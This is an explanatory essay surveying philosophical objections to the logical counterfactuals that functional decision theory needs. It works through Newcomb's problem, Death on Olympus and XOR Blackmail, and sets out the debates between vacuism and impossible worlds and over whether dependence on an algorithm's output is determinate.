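# Philosophers' doubts about the logical counterfactuals in functional decision theory

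## Why does functional decision theory need to suppose something impossible?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2017. Its two older rivals are causal decision theory (CDT), on which one should choose the act that would cause the best results, and evidential decision theory (EDT), on which one should choose the act that is the best evidence of good results. FDT shifts the choice from the act to the reasoning behind it. Its proponents treat that reasoning as a decision algorithm, a mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs, aims and observations and returns her choice. They hold that she should choose the output that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output.

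What a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact, so it could not have returned anything else. To compare two outputs, an agent using functional decision theory (FDT) therefore has to ask what would happen if the function returned something it could not have returned. Philosophers call a counterfactual conditional whose "if" part could not have been true a counterpossible. A logical counterfactual is a counterpossible about logic or mathematics. Several philosophers, including Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill, doubt that the logical counterfactuals in FDT have definite answers.

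### Newcomb's problem and the graph

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The contents of the boxes will not change, whichever option the agent takes.

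An EDT agent takes one box, because learning that she had done so would be good news about box B. A CDT agent takes both, because box A adds $1,000 whatever box B holds. An FDT agent also takes one box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) derives this verdict from a graph, which is where the impossible supposition enters.

The graph has a node for each relevant variable and arrows showing which variables depend on which. An intervention, a technique that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal reasoning, sets one variable directly and recomputes only the variables downstream of it. In the CDT agent's graph, her predisposition has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. The prediction determines the contents of box B, and the act and the contents together determine her payoff. When she intervenes on the act, only the payoff is downstream, so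 the probability p that box B is full doesn't change. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of p. She therefore takes both boxes, and because the predictor has usually foreseen this, she usually gets $1,000.

The FDT agent's graph has a different top node, the output of her decision algorithm, with one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. She sets this node. If she sets it to one-boxing, box B is full with probability 0.99, and her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she sets it to two-boxing, box B is full with probability 0.01, and her expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box.

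Yudkowsky and Soares rely on what they call subjunctive dependence. One thing subjunctively depends on another if it would differ were the other different, whether for causal or logical reasons. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. A good predictor is related to the agent in roughly the same way, so its prediction can depend on the agent's decision without a signal travelling back in time.

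EDT also recommends one-boxing, without referring to functions. The two theories disagree in cases like the smoking lesion. In this imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion both makes people love smoking and tends to give them cancer. On the simplest version of EDT, an agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes. The lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of her decision, so her graph has no arrow from her algorithm to the cancer. FDT therefore needs a relation broader than causation and narrower than correlation. Conditional probabilities alone can't provide one, so FDT's proponents turn to counterfactuals about the algorithm.

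### Why the supposition is impossible

Suppose the agent's algorithm returns "one box" when it receives these beliefs, this graph and these observations. The node in her graph stands for the output of that function on that input. A function that returned "two boxes" on the same input would be a different function. So the output is necessary. It is the same in every possible world, just as the sum of 6288 and 1048 is. Yet the $11,000 is meant to be what she could expect if that output were different.

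An FDT agent compares what would happen if her decision function had different outputs. The function has only one output, so all but one of these hypotheticals describe something impossible. This is not specific to Newcomb's problem. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, stresses that the theory needs such suppositions to make any recommendation, even in easy cases. The other outputs are impossible even though the agent does not yet know which one is real, just as 6288 + 1048 cannot be 7326 even if someone who has not done the sum wonders whether it is. MIRI's *New paper*, a 2017 post on the institute's site, compares evaluating these hypotheticals to asking how the world would look on different assumptions about the largest integer in the set {1, 2, 3}.

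Loosening the set-up to remove the impossibility would also remove the link between the agent and the predictor, because both depend on the same necessity. If a function could return different outputs for the same input from one week to the next, an accurate model of it last week would be no guide to what the agent does now, and she would have no reason to treat the prediction and her act as changing together. FDT relies on mathematical necessity when it holds that two computations of the same function must agree, but sets it aside when it asks what would follow if both had returned a different output. Asking what would happen if the agent used another function does not help either, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out.

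They also reply that CDT has the same problem. In a deterministic world a CDT agent can perform only one act, yet she still has to imagine performing others, so any principled objection to "controlling" one's algorithm should also apply to controlling one's act. The parallel has some merit, but it is weaker than they suggest. A world where a deterministic agent reaches for the other box can be consistent if its past or its laws differ from ours, but no such difference would change the sum of 6288 and 1048.

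Updateless decision theory (UDT), a forerunner of FDT that Wei Dai proposed, meets the same difficulty. A UDT agent picks a whole policy, a rule from observations to acts, by its expected value under her prior beliefs; Abram Demski, in a comment on MacAskill's critique of FDT, gives this as the theory's criterion. If she is a deterministic program and knows her own code, the program selects one policy and could not have selected another. To work out what a rival policy would have earned, she must suppose that the program selected it. Choosing policies instead of acts changes what she supposes and leaves the supposition as impossible as before. (Yudkowsky and Soares in fact prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies too, and use acts in their paper to keep the exposition simple.)

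### What the theory's authors concede

Yudkowsky and Soares would like FDT to use an operator they call *true*, which would take a logical sentence and revise the agent's probabilities to describe a scenario where that sentence holds. One could then ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false, or what an agent would earn if her algorithm returned "two boxes". They admit that they do not know how to define such an operator. Instead, they give the agent a graph that already shows how a change in any logical variable would affect everything else. She can then use Pearl's *do* operator, which sets a variable in a graph, exactly as a CDT agent does, but on a different node.

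The FDT calculation depends heavily on the graph. If one deletes the arrow from the algorithm to the prediction, it becomes the CDT calculation, in which box B is full with probability p on either supposition and two-boxing wins by $1,000. The gap between $990,000 and $11,000 comes from that arrow, together with the predictor's accuracy. But anyone who draws the arrow has already answered a logical counterfactual, namely whether the prediction would have been different if the function had returned something else. The arithmetic that follows is sound, but it can't support that answer because it assumes it.

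Pearl explained how to find the arrows in a causal graph from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares have no equivalent method for subjunctive dependence, and they are unsure whether anyone can construct a satisfactory one within Pearl's framework. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and they say the theory's main drawback relative to CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning.

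Still, they hold that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". They argue that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", even though either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a particular predictor's prediction would change if the FDT algorithm had a different output, and can do so without a general theory of the impossible. People already cope with such questions, since they can often tell when someone is predicting them and can think about what their choices imply for the prediction.

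The argument from mathematics conflates supposing something that may be true with supposing something one knows to be false. A mathematician who explores the negation of an unproved conjecture does not know whether that negation is false, and if she derives a contradiction from it, she has refuted it and gives it up. An FDT agent has to keep using her supposition after she has worked out that it is false. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such an agent, Fiona. She can follow the argument for one-boxing, so she is almost certain that her algorithm returns "one box" and about 99% sure that box B is full. She must still believe that if she took both boxes, box B would probably be empty. If she kept her actual beliefs about the box fixed while she imagined taking both, she would take both.

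Probability theory has the same gap. The usual definition sets the probability of A given B equal to the probability of both divided by the probability of B. Once the agent is certain that B is false, the divisor is zero and the conditional probability is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that they have no definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences. In its own post, MIRI treats reasoning under logical uncertainty and reasoning about logical counterfactuals as separate problems, which undercuts the analogy with mathematical conjectures. MIRI notes that logical induction, a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to conjectures, does not show how to calculate expected utilities for inconsistent scenarios.

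Their appeal to narrow questions is more promising. If the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's algorithm on the same input, it is hard to imagine one output changing without the other. But a narrow question helps only if it has an answer. On vacuism, the view that every counterpossible is trivially true, "if Fiona's algorithm returned 'two boxes', box B would be empty" and "if Fiona's algorithm returned 'two boxes', box B would be full" are both true. Ordinary human skill at handling predictors may involve nothing impossible. A person who asks what her friends would have expected of her if she had been less honest is imagining a character she could have had.

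### Cheating Death in Damascus

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) is the fullest case for FDT in a philosophy journal. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, says that he never believed FDT and mostly favoured CDT when they wrote the paper. Bentham's Bulldog first counted him among FDT's adherents, then corrected the post.

They start from what decision theorists call a dependency hypothesis, a set of conditionals that gives, for each option, the state of the world that would result. For CDT each conditional has the form "if I were to do a, then s would be the case". For FDT it becomes "if my algorithm, on this input, were to return a, then s would be the case". An agent is usually unsure which hypothesis is correct, so she spreads her credence over several. In terms of graphs, the value of an option is

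U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(a, s)

where P is the agent's probability function, G her graph of dependencies, and u(a, s) the utility of doing a in state s. The sum runs over all the states s. The CDT formula is the same except that the intervention falls on the act. Levinstein and Soares compress the difference into a slogan: "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

Their main example against CDT is Death on Olympus. Death, who predicts people perfectly, has already chosen where to look for the agent tomorrow. If she is somewhere else, she lives forever, which she values at $1,000. She can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo at no cost, or she can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods, which she values at $1,501. Dying there therefore gives her a net gain of $500, while surviving there gives her a net loss of $1.

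| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agent stays in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Agent climbs Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

A CDT agent treats Death's location as beyond her influence and compares the rows one column at a time. In every column both cities have higher payoffs than Olympus, so she goes to one of them, finds Death there and gets 0. An FDT agent thinks Death's location would vary with the output of her algorithm, so she compares only the payoffs on the diagonal, which are 0, 0 and 500. She climbs Olympus and gets 500.

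An EDT agent also climbs, so the example is evidence against CDT but doesn't support logical counterfactuals. To support them, Levinstein and Soares need a second case, XOR Blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. Once she has the letter, paying is excellent evidence that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays. An FDT agent reasons that her algorithm affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites. If t is the probability of termites, a policy of paying has an expected cost of $1,000,000 × t + $1,000 × (1 − t), and a policy of refusing has an expected cost of $1,000,000 × t. Refusing saves $1,000 × (1 − t) on average,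 so she refuses. Someone who accepts both verdicts, climbing in the first case and refusing in the second, and wants one theory that gives both, has a reason to look for a kind of dependence that neither CDT nor EDT recognises. This is the paper's best reason for tolerating impossible suppositions, but it doesn't show that they make sense.

Levinstein and Soares grant that there is no full theory of logical counterfactuals, or of when two different algorithms are similar enough to vary together, and that this leaves FDT underspecified in important respects. They set both problems aside because they think the verdicts are clear in all the cases they discuss. They rely on the claim that several instances of one function must vary together, whatever the right theory of logical counterfactuals turns out to be. This is reasonable enough for Death on Olympus, at least if Death predicts by running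 a copy of the agent's algorithm.

It is less convincing for some of their other examples. In Psychopath Button, a case from the philosopher Andy Egan, the agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She badly wants to live, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Levinstein and Soares say it is "less clear" how to model this for FDT, and they mention several options. They settle on a graph where the algorithm's possible outputs determine whether she is a psychopath, so she doesn't press the button. In another, psychopathy bypasses her reasoning and partly controls her actions directly. They also describe Murder Lesion as underspecified for FDT. In both cases, the modeller has to decide what depends on the algorithm before the theory can recommend anything.

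## Can an impossible supposition have definite consequences?

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he published parts of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). One of his complaints is that they say very little about how an agent should revise her probabilities when she supposes that her algorithm returns something it can't return. As far as he knows, there are no good models for supposing impossible propositions, and the most familiar practice that resembles such supposing would ruin the theory.

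Mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions when they use reductio ad absurdum. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one, multiplies all the primes together and adds 1. No prime divides the result, so it would be a prime larger than the largest. Mathematicians accept "if A were the case, B would be the case" whenever they can derive B from A, even if B is a contradiction. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Take an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem whose algorithm in fact returns "one box". If she reasons from suppositions as mathematicians do, she has to accept both that box B would have been empty if the algorithm had returned "two boxes" and that it would have held $1,000,000. She can still put a value on one-boxing, since that supposition is true, but she has no definite value for two-boxing to compare it with.

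### The case for vacuism

The standard theory of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the 1960s and 1970s, has the same result. On their account, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if and only if B holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds. The closest worlds are those most like ours in the respects that matter in the context. For example, "if it hadn't snowed last night, John's train wouldn't have been late" is true if the train is on time in all the worlds that differ from ours only as much as the missing snow requires. If A is impossible, there are no worlds where A holds, and so none where A holds and B fails. The conditional is then true whatever B is. The view that all counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are true in this way is called vacuism.

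Vacuism, the view that every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true, has a result that most people find surprising. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed that he had squared the circle, a geometrical construction that is impossible. Daniel Nolan asks whether sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared if Hobbes had secretly managed it. It seems plain that they wouldn't have, but on vacuism it is true both that they wouldn't have cared and that they would have.

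Williamson defends vacuism in *Counterpossibles* (2015), partly on grounds of simplicity. In a standard semantics, the truth of "If A were the case, B would be the case" depends only on the set of possible worlds where A is true and the set where A and B are both true. When A is impossible, both sets are empty whatever B is, so every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent has the same truth value. "If A were the case, A would be the case" is surely always true, so all of them are true. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to let the truth of a counterfactual depend on something besides possible worlds.

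Williamson also argues from mathematical practice. One version of the proof about primes uses two conditionals. If there were a largest prime p, then p! + 1 (the product of all the numbers up to p, plus 1) would be prime, because no smaller prime would divide it. It would also be composite, because it is larger than p. Non-vacuists want to evaluate impossible antecedents at worlds where such derivations can fail. Williamson objects that they then risk counting as false the conditionals that the proof needs.

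Williamson thinks a rule of thumb misleads us about the children in South America. People who accept either "if A, then B" or "if A, then not-B" reject the other. In his own case, he pictures Hobbes doing geometry alone in a room, judges that the children wouldn't have cared, and so feels inclined to deny that they would have. The impossibility of the construction plays no part in this. The rule is reliable as long as A is possible, which it usually is. He compares the example to "every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs". People are inclined to call this false because they accept that every dolphin in Oxford lacks arms and legs. But there are no dolphins in Oxford, so both sentences are true in standard logic.

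If Williamson is right, Yudkowsky and Soares's appeal to people's skill at handling predictors is much weaker. Someone who applied the rule of thumb would also feel sure that box B would be empty and not full. Williamson says that when an antecedent entails both a statement and its negation, the rule leads people to reject whichever they reach second.

### The case for impossible worlds

Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, starts from the fact that people often reason about theories that could not be true. Set theorists disagree about the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. If mathematical truths are necessary, one side believes something impossible, yet each side can work out what would be true if the other were right. Nolan also thinks that Leibniz's and Spinoza's metaphysics are both necessarily false, and that it would be absurd for a historian to be unable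 to tell them apart for that reason. He does not rest his case on reductio proofs, because he thinks a good reductio differs from a jumble of irrelevant steps in that each step is obviously valid. A vacuist, who holds that every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is trivially true, can say the same.

Nolan's proposal keeps the Stalnaker–Lewis account but adds impossible worlds. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, the children would have cared" is false if they don't care in some of the closest worlds where he squares it, even though none of those worlds is possible. To protect ordinary counterfactuals, Nolan suggests the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, which says that any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible world. When an antecedent is possible, the closest worlds where it holds are therefore all possible, and the usual logic is unchanged.

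However, Kocurek points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) that Nolan's condition conflicts with the version of FDT that relies on impossible suppositions. An FDT agent has to remain certain that she is running the same function while she supposes that her algorithm returns something else. But "my algorithm returns 'two boxes'" describes a possible situation, because she could have been running a different function. On Nolan's condition, the worlds where she runs a different function are closer than any world where the same function has a different output. So the agent must either give up the condition or name the function itself in her supposition.

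*Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) answers Williamson with a simple semantics of this kind. At a possible world, "A and B" is true just when A and B are both true there, and so on for the other connectives. At an impossible world, the semantics assigns each sentence a truth value directly, so "A and B" can be true while A is false. One possible world and one impossible world are enough to make a counterpossible false. Suppose A is a contradiction, and the only world that matters for supposing A is the impossible one, where A is true and B is false. Then "if A were true, B would be true" is false at the possible world.

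Their reply about reductio is that context determines what people hold fixed when they suppose something. In the middle of a proof, mathematicians hold fixed the facts about addition and multiplication, so both conditionals about p! + 1 are true. In a debate about whether there is a largest number, they might not hold those facts fixed. Berto and colleagues illustrate this with another of Nolan's examples. A teacher asks for the sum of 5 and 7, and a student answers 11. If 5 + 7 were 13, would the student have been right? It seems obvious that the answer would still have been wrong. Williamson had argued earlier that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more steps 0 would be 1, so a student who gave 0 right answers would have given 1. Berto and colleagues think this argument holds fixed how sums change when one adds or subtracts 1, which anyone who supposes that 5 +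 7 is 13 has reason to give up. To judge the answer still wrong, one only has to hold fixed that the teacher asked for 5 + 7, the student said 11, and 11 isn't 13.

They also have a good objection to the rule of thumb. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be Tuesday" both seem false. Under the rule, people reject one conditional only after accepting its opposite, so the rule can't explain why they reject both. Their other counterexample is that "it would be raining" and "it would not be raining" both seem true on the same supposition. This one is weaker, because Williamson himself uses such pairs to show that the rule has exceptions.

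*Against Vacuism* draws a related distinction between reasoning from a claim to test or refute it and supposing the claim, whether or not it is true, to see what would then be the case. Mathematicians who use reductio are doing the first, whereas an FDT agent has to do the second. If the distinction holds, Schwarz's first worry is not fatal. He says that FDT is doomed if subjunctive supposition works as it does in reductio, and there is a decent case that it works differently.

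However, Berto and colleagues have to give up the principle that whatever follows logically from a supposition's consequences is also a consequence of that supposition. If they kept it, any contradiction would lead to every other contradiction. This raises a practical problem for an FDT agent. She has to infer "the predictor expected two boxes" from "the function returns 'two boxes'" and "the predictor computed the same function", but she must not also infer from the function's definition that it returns "one box". Both inferences are valid, so she needs some further reason to make the first and refuse the second.

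A later suggestion by Daniel Nolan makes such a reason harder to find. Williamson thinks that people evaluate conditionals by supposing the antecedent and seeing what follows. In *Conditionals, Supposition, and Euthyphro*, Nolan (2022) develops the opposite view, that the conditionals people already accept guide what they take to follow from a supposition. If so, an agent can't discover what would be in the box by vividly imagining a different output, because what she imagines will reflect what she already believed about the connection between the output and the box's contents.

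### Counterpossibles that mathematicians use

Intuitions about Hobbes are weak evidence against a theory as simple as vacuism. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, offers stronger evidence from relative computability theory, an established branch of mathematics that seems to be about counterpossibles. The theory compares problems that no algorithm can solve. These include the validity problem (deciding whether a given sentence of predicate logic is logically valid), the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), and the problem of deciding which sentences of arithmetic are true. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm decides validity. Jenny argues that this is necessary, because algorithms are abstract objects, which exist either necessarily or not at all.

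Computability theorists accept that if an algorithm could decide validity, an algorithm could also decide halting. They reject the claim that if an algorithm could decide validity, an algorithm could also decide arithmetical truth. The textbook author Martin Davis introduces the field with the question "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?" Vacuism implies that the answer is "everything" whenever P is unsolvable. Any undecidable problem would then reduce to any other, and computability theorists would have nothing left to study. Jenny argues that philosophers should be humble enough to give up vacuism rather than a working science.

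Mathematicians establish the difference with oracle machines. An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can also look up the correct answer to any instance of some problem. A machine with an oracle for validity can use its answers to decide whether a given program halts, but no such machine can decide which arithmetical statements are true. Both results are theorems, and neither proof supposes anything impossible.

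In a vacuist reply, *The counterpossibles of science* argues that scientists can make good use of counterpossibles without being committed to any of them being false. It explains our understanding of reducibility by a heuristic in which people reason from the antecedent to the consequent while ignoring that the antecedent is impossible. Williamson likewise insists that a vacuous truth can be informative. "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true on his view, but it would not have helped Andrew Wiles prove the theorem, because nobody could have known it without already having a proof.

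This may be enough to reconcile vacuism with computability theory, but it does not help FDT. FDT has to give "box B would be full" a lower probability than "box B would be empty" on the same supposition, and it can't do that if both are certain. So FDT needs non-vacuism, and Jenny's examples are probably the best evidence for it. But in those examples, theorems about oracle machines determine which conditionals about computability are true. FDT lacks an equivalent, because no theorem determines in general which predictions would change along with an agent's algorithm.

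Formal logics of counterpossibles don't fill that gap. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, divide impossible situations into two kinds. In some, such as one where gold has atomic number 50, classical logic still applies, so one can reason normally about whether gold would be a metal. In others, which they call anti-logical worlds, the laws of logic can fail, and the model assigns a truth value to every sentence directly. They put Hobbes's squaring of the circle in this second group, and a function with the wrong output presumably belongs there too. Their stronger system requires every supposition, even a contradiction, to pick out at least one world, so that no conditional is true merely because there are no worlds to check. Both of their systems are consistent and decidable. They also report Rohan French's 2024 proof that non-vacuists can recover every theorem of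 vacuist logic by adding a condition that the antecedent is possible. For a finer classification of such logics, they cite *Classical Counterpossibles* (2022) by French, Patrick Girard and David Ripley. So non-vacuism need not be incoherent or weak. But in Huang and Wen's system, whoever builds the model chooses the truth values that settle whether sick children are cured in the worlds where Hobbes succeeds.

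### Whether the probabilities still add up

Schwarz's second worry would remain even if impossible suppositions had definite consequences. An FDT agent who supposes a different output presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, since she couldn't calculate anything if she began to doubt that 0 and 1 are different numbers. Elementary facts of that sort entail that her function returns "one box". In the probability calculus, whatever follows from a certainty is also certain, so she should give "one box" probability 1 and "two boxes" probability 0. But supposing that her function returns "two boxes" requires her to give that output probability 1. The resulting assignment isn't a probability function, and it is unclear what an expected utility calculated from it would mean.

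Williamson reaches a similar conclusion by considering conditional probability. Some theories treat conditional probability as basic, which avoids dividing by zero, but that approach fails if the condition holds nowhere in the space of possibilities. Such a condition entails everything, so B and not-B would each have probability 1 given it, although their probabilities should add up to 1. He thinks changing the rules of probability to allow for such cases would be "a fool's bargain".

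The worry also affects Yudkowsky and Soares's use of a representation theorem from the philosopher James Joyce. The theorem shows that an agent whose conditional preferences and judgements of likelihood satisfy certain axioms will want to maximise expected utility, but it leaves open how she should suppose that she performs an act. Yudkowsky and Soares present EDT, CDT and FDT as three ways of doing so. Schwarz doubts that FDT fits the theorem, which assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes something.

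He sees a second mismatch. Joyce's theorem concerns suppositions on which the agent performs the act in question, but supposing that FDT recommends an act doesn't guarantee that the agent performs it. If FDT recommends refusing to pay blackmailers, for example, a blackmailer who foresees this will probably not make a threat, and then the agent never refuses anyone. This problem would arise even if the supposition about FDT were possible.

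Kocurek, who favours CDT, responds to the worry about coherence. He starts with the simplest case, where an agent supposes "A and not-A". She gives this probability 1, so she seems to give probability 1 to both A and not-A, which would break the rule that the probability of not-A is 1 minus the probability of A. But Kocurek thinks "not" has two meanings here. Theorists state the rule using their own classical negation, on which not-A covers exactly the cases where A fails, but they describe the agent's supposition using her negation, which may work differently. An intuitionist, for example, may be less than certain of "A or not-A" as she understands it and still have coherent probabilities, because they obey the rule when the theorist describes them in classical terms.

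Here ¬A is the agent's negation of A, and −A is the theorist's. In this example, A is "it is raining", and under the supposition only the agent's "not" changes its meaning, so that "it is not raining" is also true when there is only a drizzle. If she is certain, under the supposition, that it is drizzling, then A, ¬A and their conjunction all have probability 1. The theorist's −A covers the cases where A fails, and its probability is 1 − 1 = 0, as the rule requires. The agent has therefore supposed something she would express as a contradiction, without violating any axiom.

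One might object that she has merely changed the subject, since a drizzle isn't a contradiction. Nolan rejects a similar move about rival logics, arguing that classical logicians and intuitionists often disagree about negation rather than just using the word in different senses. Kocurek's claim, however, is about supposition, not about what people mean when they disagree. He holds that to suppose something impossible is to change how one interprets the words used to state it. One then looks for pairs of an interpretation and a world that make the antecedent true, and checks whether they also make the consequent true. He and Ethan Jerzak showed in 2021 that, for a simple language with counterfactuals, this method yields the same logic as impossible worlds.

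The reply deals with the probability axioms, at least for this simple case. But a great many interpretations are possible, and Kocurek says that agents consider only a few "reasonable" ones. Which ones are reasonable depends on the context, and he has no general account of this. He suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial and error which similarity orderings or dependency graphs yield the most utility in typical situations, though he would prefer an explanation of how an agent ought to assess a counterpossible.

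In Newcomb's problem, the value of two-boxing depends on which world the agent uses to evaluate the supposition. Let f be the function she actually computes, which returns "one box". To suppose that f returns "two boxes", she reinterprets "f" as a name for another function, g, that does return "two boxes". She must then choose a world to go with this interpretation. In one candidate, both she and the predictor's model compute g, and two-boxing is worth $11,000, as in FDT's own calculation. In another, she computes g but the predictor modelled her original function. Box B is then full with probability 0.99, so two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, $1,000 more than one-boxing. Both worlds make the supposition true and keep the probabilities coherent. FDT recommends one-boxing only if the agent has a reason to use the first world, and showing that some counterpossibles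 are false doesn't give her that reason.

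## Is there a fact about what else would change if the algorithm's output were different?

Even if some counterpossibles are false and an FDT agent can coherently suppose a different output, she still has to know what else would then be different, and above all whether the prediction would be. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) argues that no fact determines the answer.

In one argument, MacAskill applies the standard account of counterfactuals and tries to imagine the closest world where the output is different, such as one where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so if one sum came out differently, either the whole of mathematics would be different or every mathematical statement would be true, since everything follows from a contradiction. Either way, he imagines a world without atoms or electrons, and so without anything of value.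 An FDT agent who evaluated her options like this would be comparing one real outcome with worlds that contain nothing of value. Whatever output her algorithm in fact returned would look best, as long as its results were good.

Non-vacuists can resist this because their impossible worlds can combine a different output with ordinary physics, and an agent choosing between boxes has good reason to hold physics fixed. But nothing so far stops her from also holding the prediction fixed. She needs a rule under which the predictor's computation changes but the rest of the physical world doesn't.

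### Predictors who never run the algorithm

Under FDT, if the agent's algorithm had a different output, so would everything else that runs that algorithm. MacAskill objects that most predictors don't run it. A predictor might know only whether the agent is Scottish or English, and that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. It might know how the agent has chosen before, or it might have painted the transparent box green because the agent loves green and will struggle to leave that box behind. Such a predictor needn't be very accurate, since with the usual payoffs one-boxing has the higher expected value for an EDT agent if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

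On the most natural reading, FDT treats these cases as mere correlation and recommends two-boxing, as CDT does. MacAskill thinks the theory then loses much of its motivation, because the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Counting similar algorithms as well doesn't help, since a rule about nationality is nothing like a person's deliberation. FDT's defenders could still insist that the prediction depends on the agent's output, but nobody can check this without an account of dependence, which is why MacAskill calls FDT a "promissory note".

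Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders accept two-boxing when the predictor relies only on a trait such as nationality. This seems a better option than MacAskill allows. An agent who knows that she is Scottish, and that the predictor considered nothing else, already knows that box B is full. Her choice gives her no further evidence about it, so even an EDT agent would take both boxes. Such cases favour one-boxing only if the agent doesn't know the trait that the predictor used.

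*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a predictor that goes by eye colour alone. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people two-box and that the agent has blue eyes. Levinstein and Soares hold that the prediction doesn't depend on her algorithm, so she should take both boxes. They reach the opposite conclusion about an appointment book that lists where she will be on any given day. Death may know nothing about how she thinks and just look up her location in the book. If she considers the book reliable, they say, its entry depends on her decision procedure, so it lists Damascus because her procedure returns "stay".

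Levinstein and Soares add that Death's decision will depend on her algorithm whatever means he uses, as long as he is reliable. That can't be true in general, because the eye-colour predictor is reliable too, at least about blue-eyed people. The difference must be that if her algorithm had returned something else, the book would have had a different entry, but her eyes would have been the same colour. This is plausible if the compiler of the book studied her reasoning, and much less so if he worked from a list of eye colours. They don't explain how the entries got there.

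According to a footnote, an agent can partly infer dependencies from her conditional probabilities, because FDT uses Pearl's graphs. This works for eye colour because, once she takes her eye colour into account, her act and the prediction are statistically independent, so she has no reason to connect them in the graph.

Conditional probabilities, however, cannot distinguish a pair of cases from Bentham's Bulldog. A gene goes with two-boxing 99.9% of the time. One box holds $1,000, and the other holds $3,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that one. In the first case, the predictor checks for the gene. In the second, it runs a simulation that is 99.9% accurate and errs in exactly the cases where the gene doesn't match the choice, so the two methods always give the same prediction. By conditional probability, one-boxing is worth 0.999 × $3,000 = $2,997 in either case, and two-boxing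 is worth 0.001 × $3,000 + $1,000 = $1,003. Bentham's Bulldog says that FDT recommends two-boxing with the gene and one-boxing with the simulation, and finds it absurd that the answer depends on which method the predictor used.

Some commenters replied that FDT recommends two-boxing in both cases. They reasoned that if the simulation always agrees with the gene, a different output from the agent's algorithm couldn't have changed the simulation's result. Their reasoning is consistent, but it holds fixed the match between simulation and gene and gives up the match between simulation and agent. Someone who held fixed the second match and gave up the first would one-box. The statistics are the same either way, so we can't use them to choose which match to hold fixed.

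### Two calculators and the US economy

Even when the predictor does run a simulation, MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm it runs. He imagines an ordinary calculator that shows 5 when someone enters 2 + 3, and a foreign one that shows −5 because it displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then returns its negative, which is a different algorithm. If people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical processes here, and that the rest is interpretation. If so, whether an FDT agent should one-box or two-box depends on how the predictor's computer is interpreted.

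The calculators are a weaker example than he needs. The foreign calculator adds the numbers on both readings, which differ only over whether it then reverses the sign. So if 2 + 3 were 6, the calculator would show −6 on either reading. A commenter on the 2026 post by Bentham's Bulldog similarly says that the calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. A predictor who recorded her simulation's results in code would be no worse at predicting.

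MacAskill's other example is harder to dismiss. On most accounts of physical computation, a process runs an algorithm if its physical states can be mapped onto the algorithm's states, and there are usually many possible mappings. So the process behind some part of the US economy might run the agent's algorithm. Supposing a different output would then mean supposing a different economy as well as a different prediction, and the agent might have to count a recession when calculating the value of taking both boxes.

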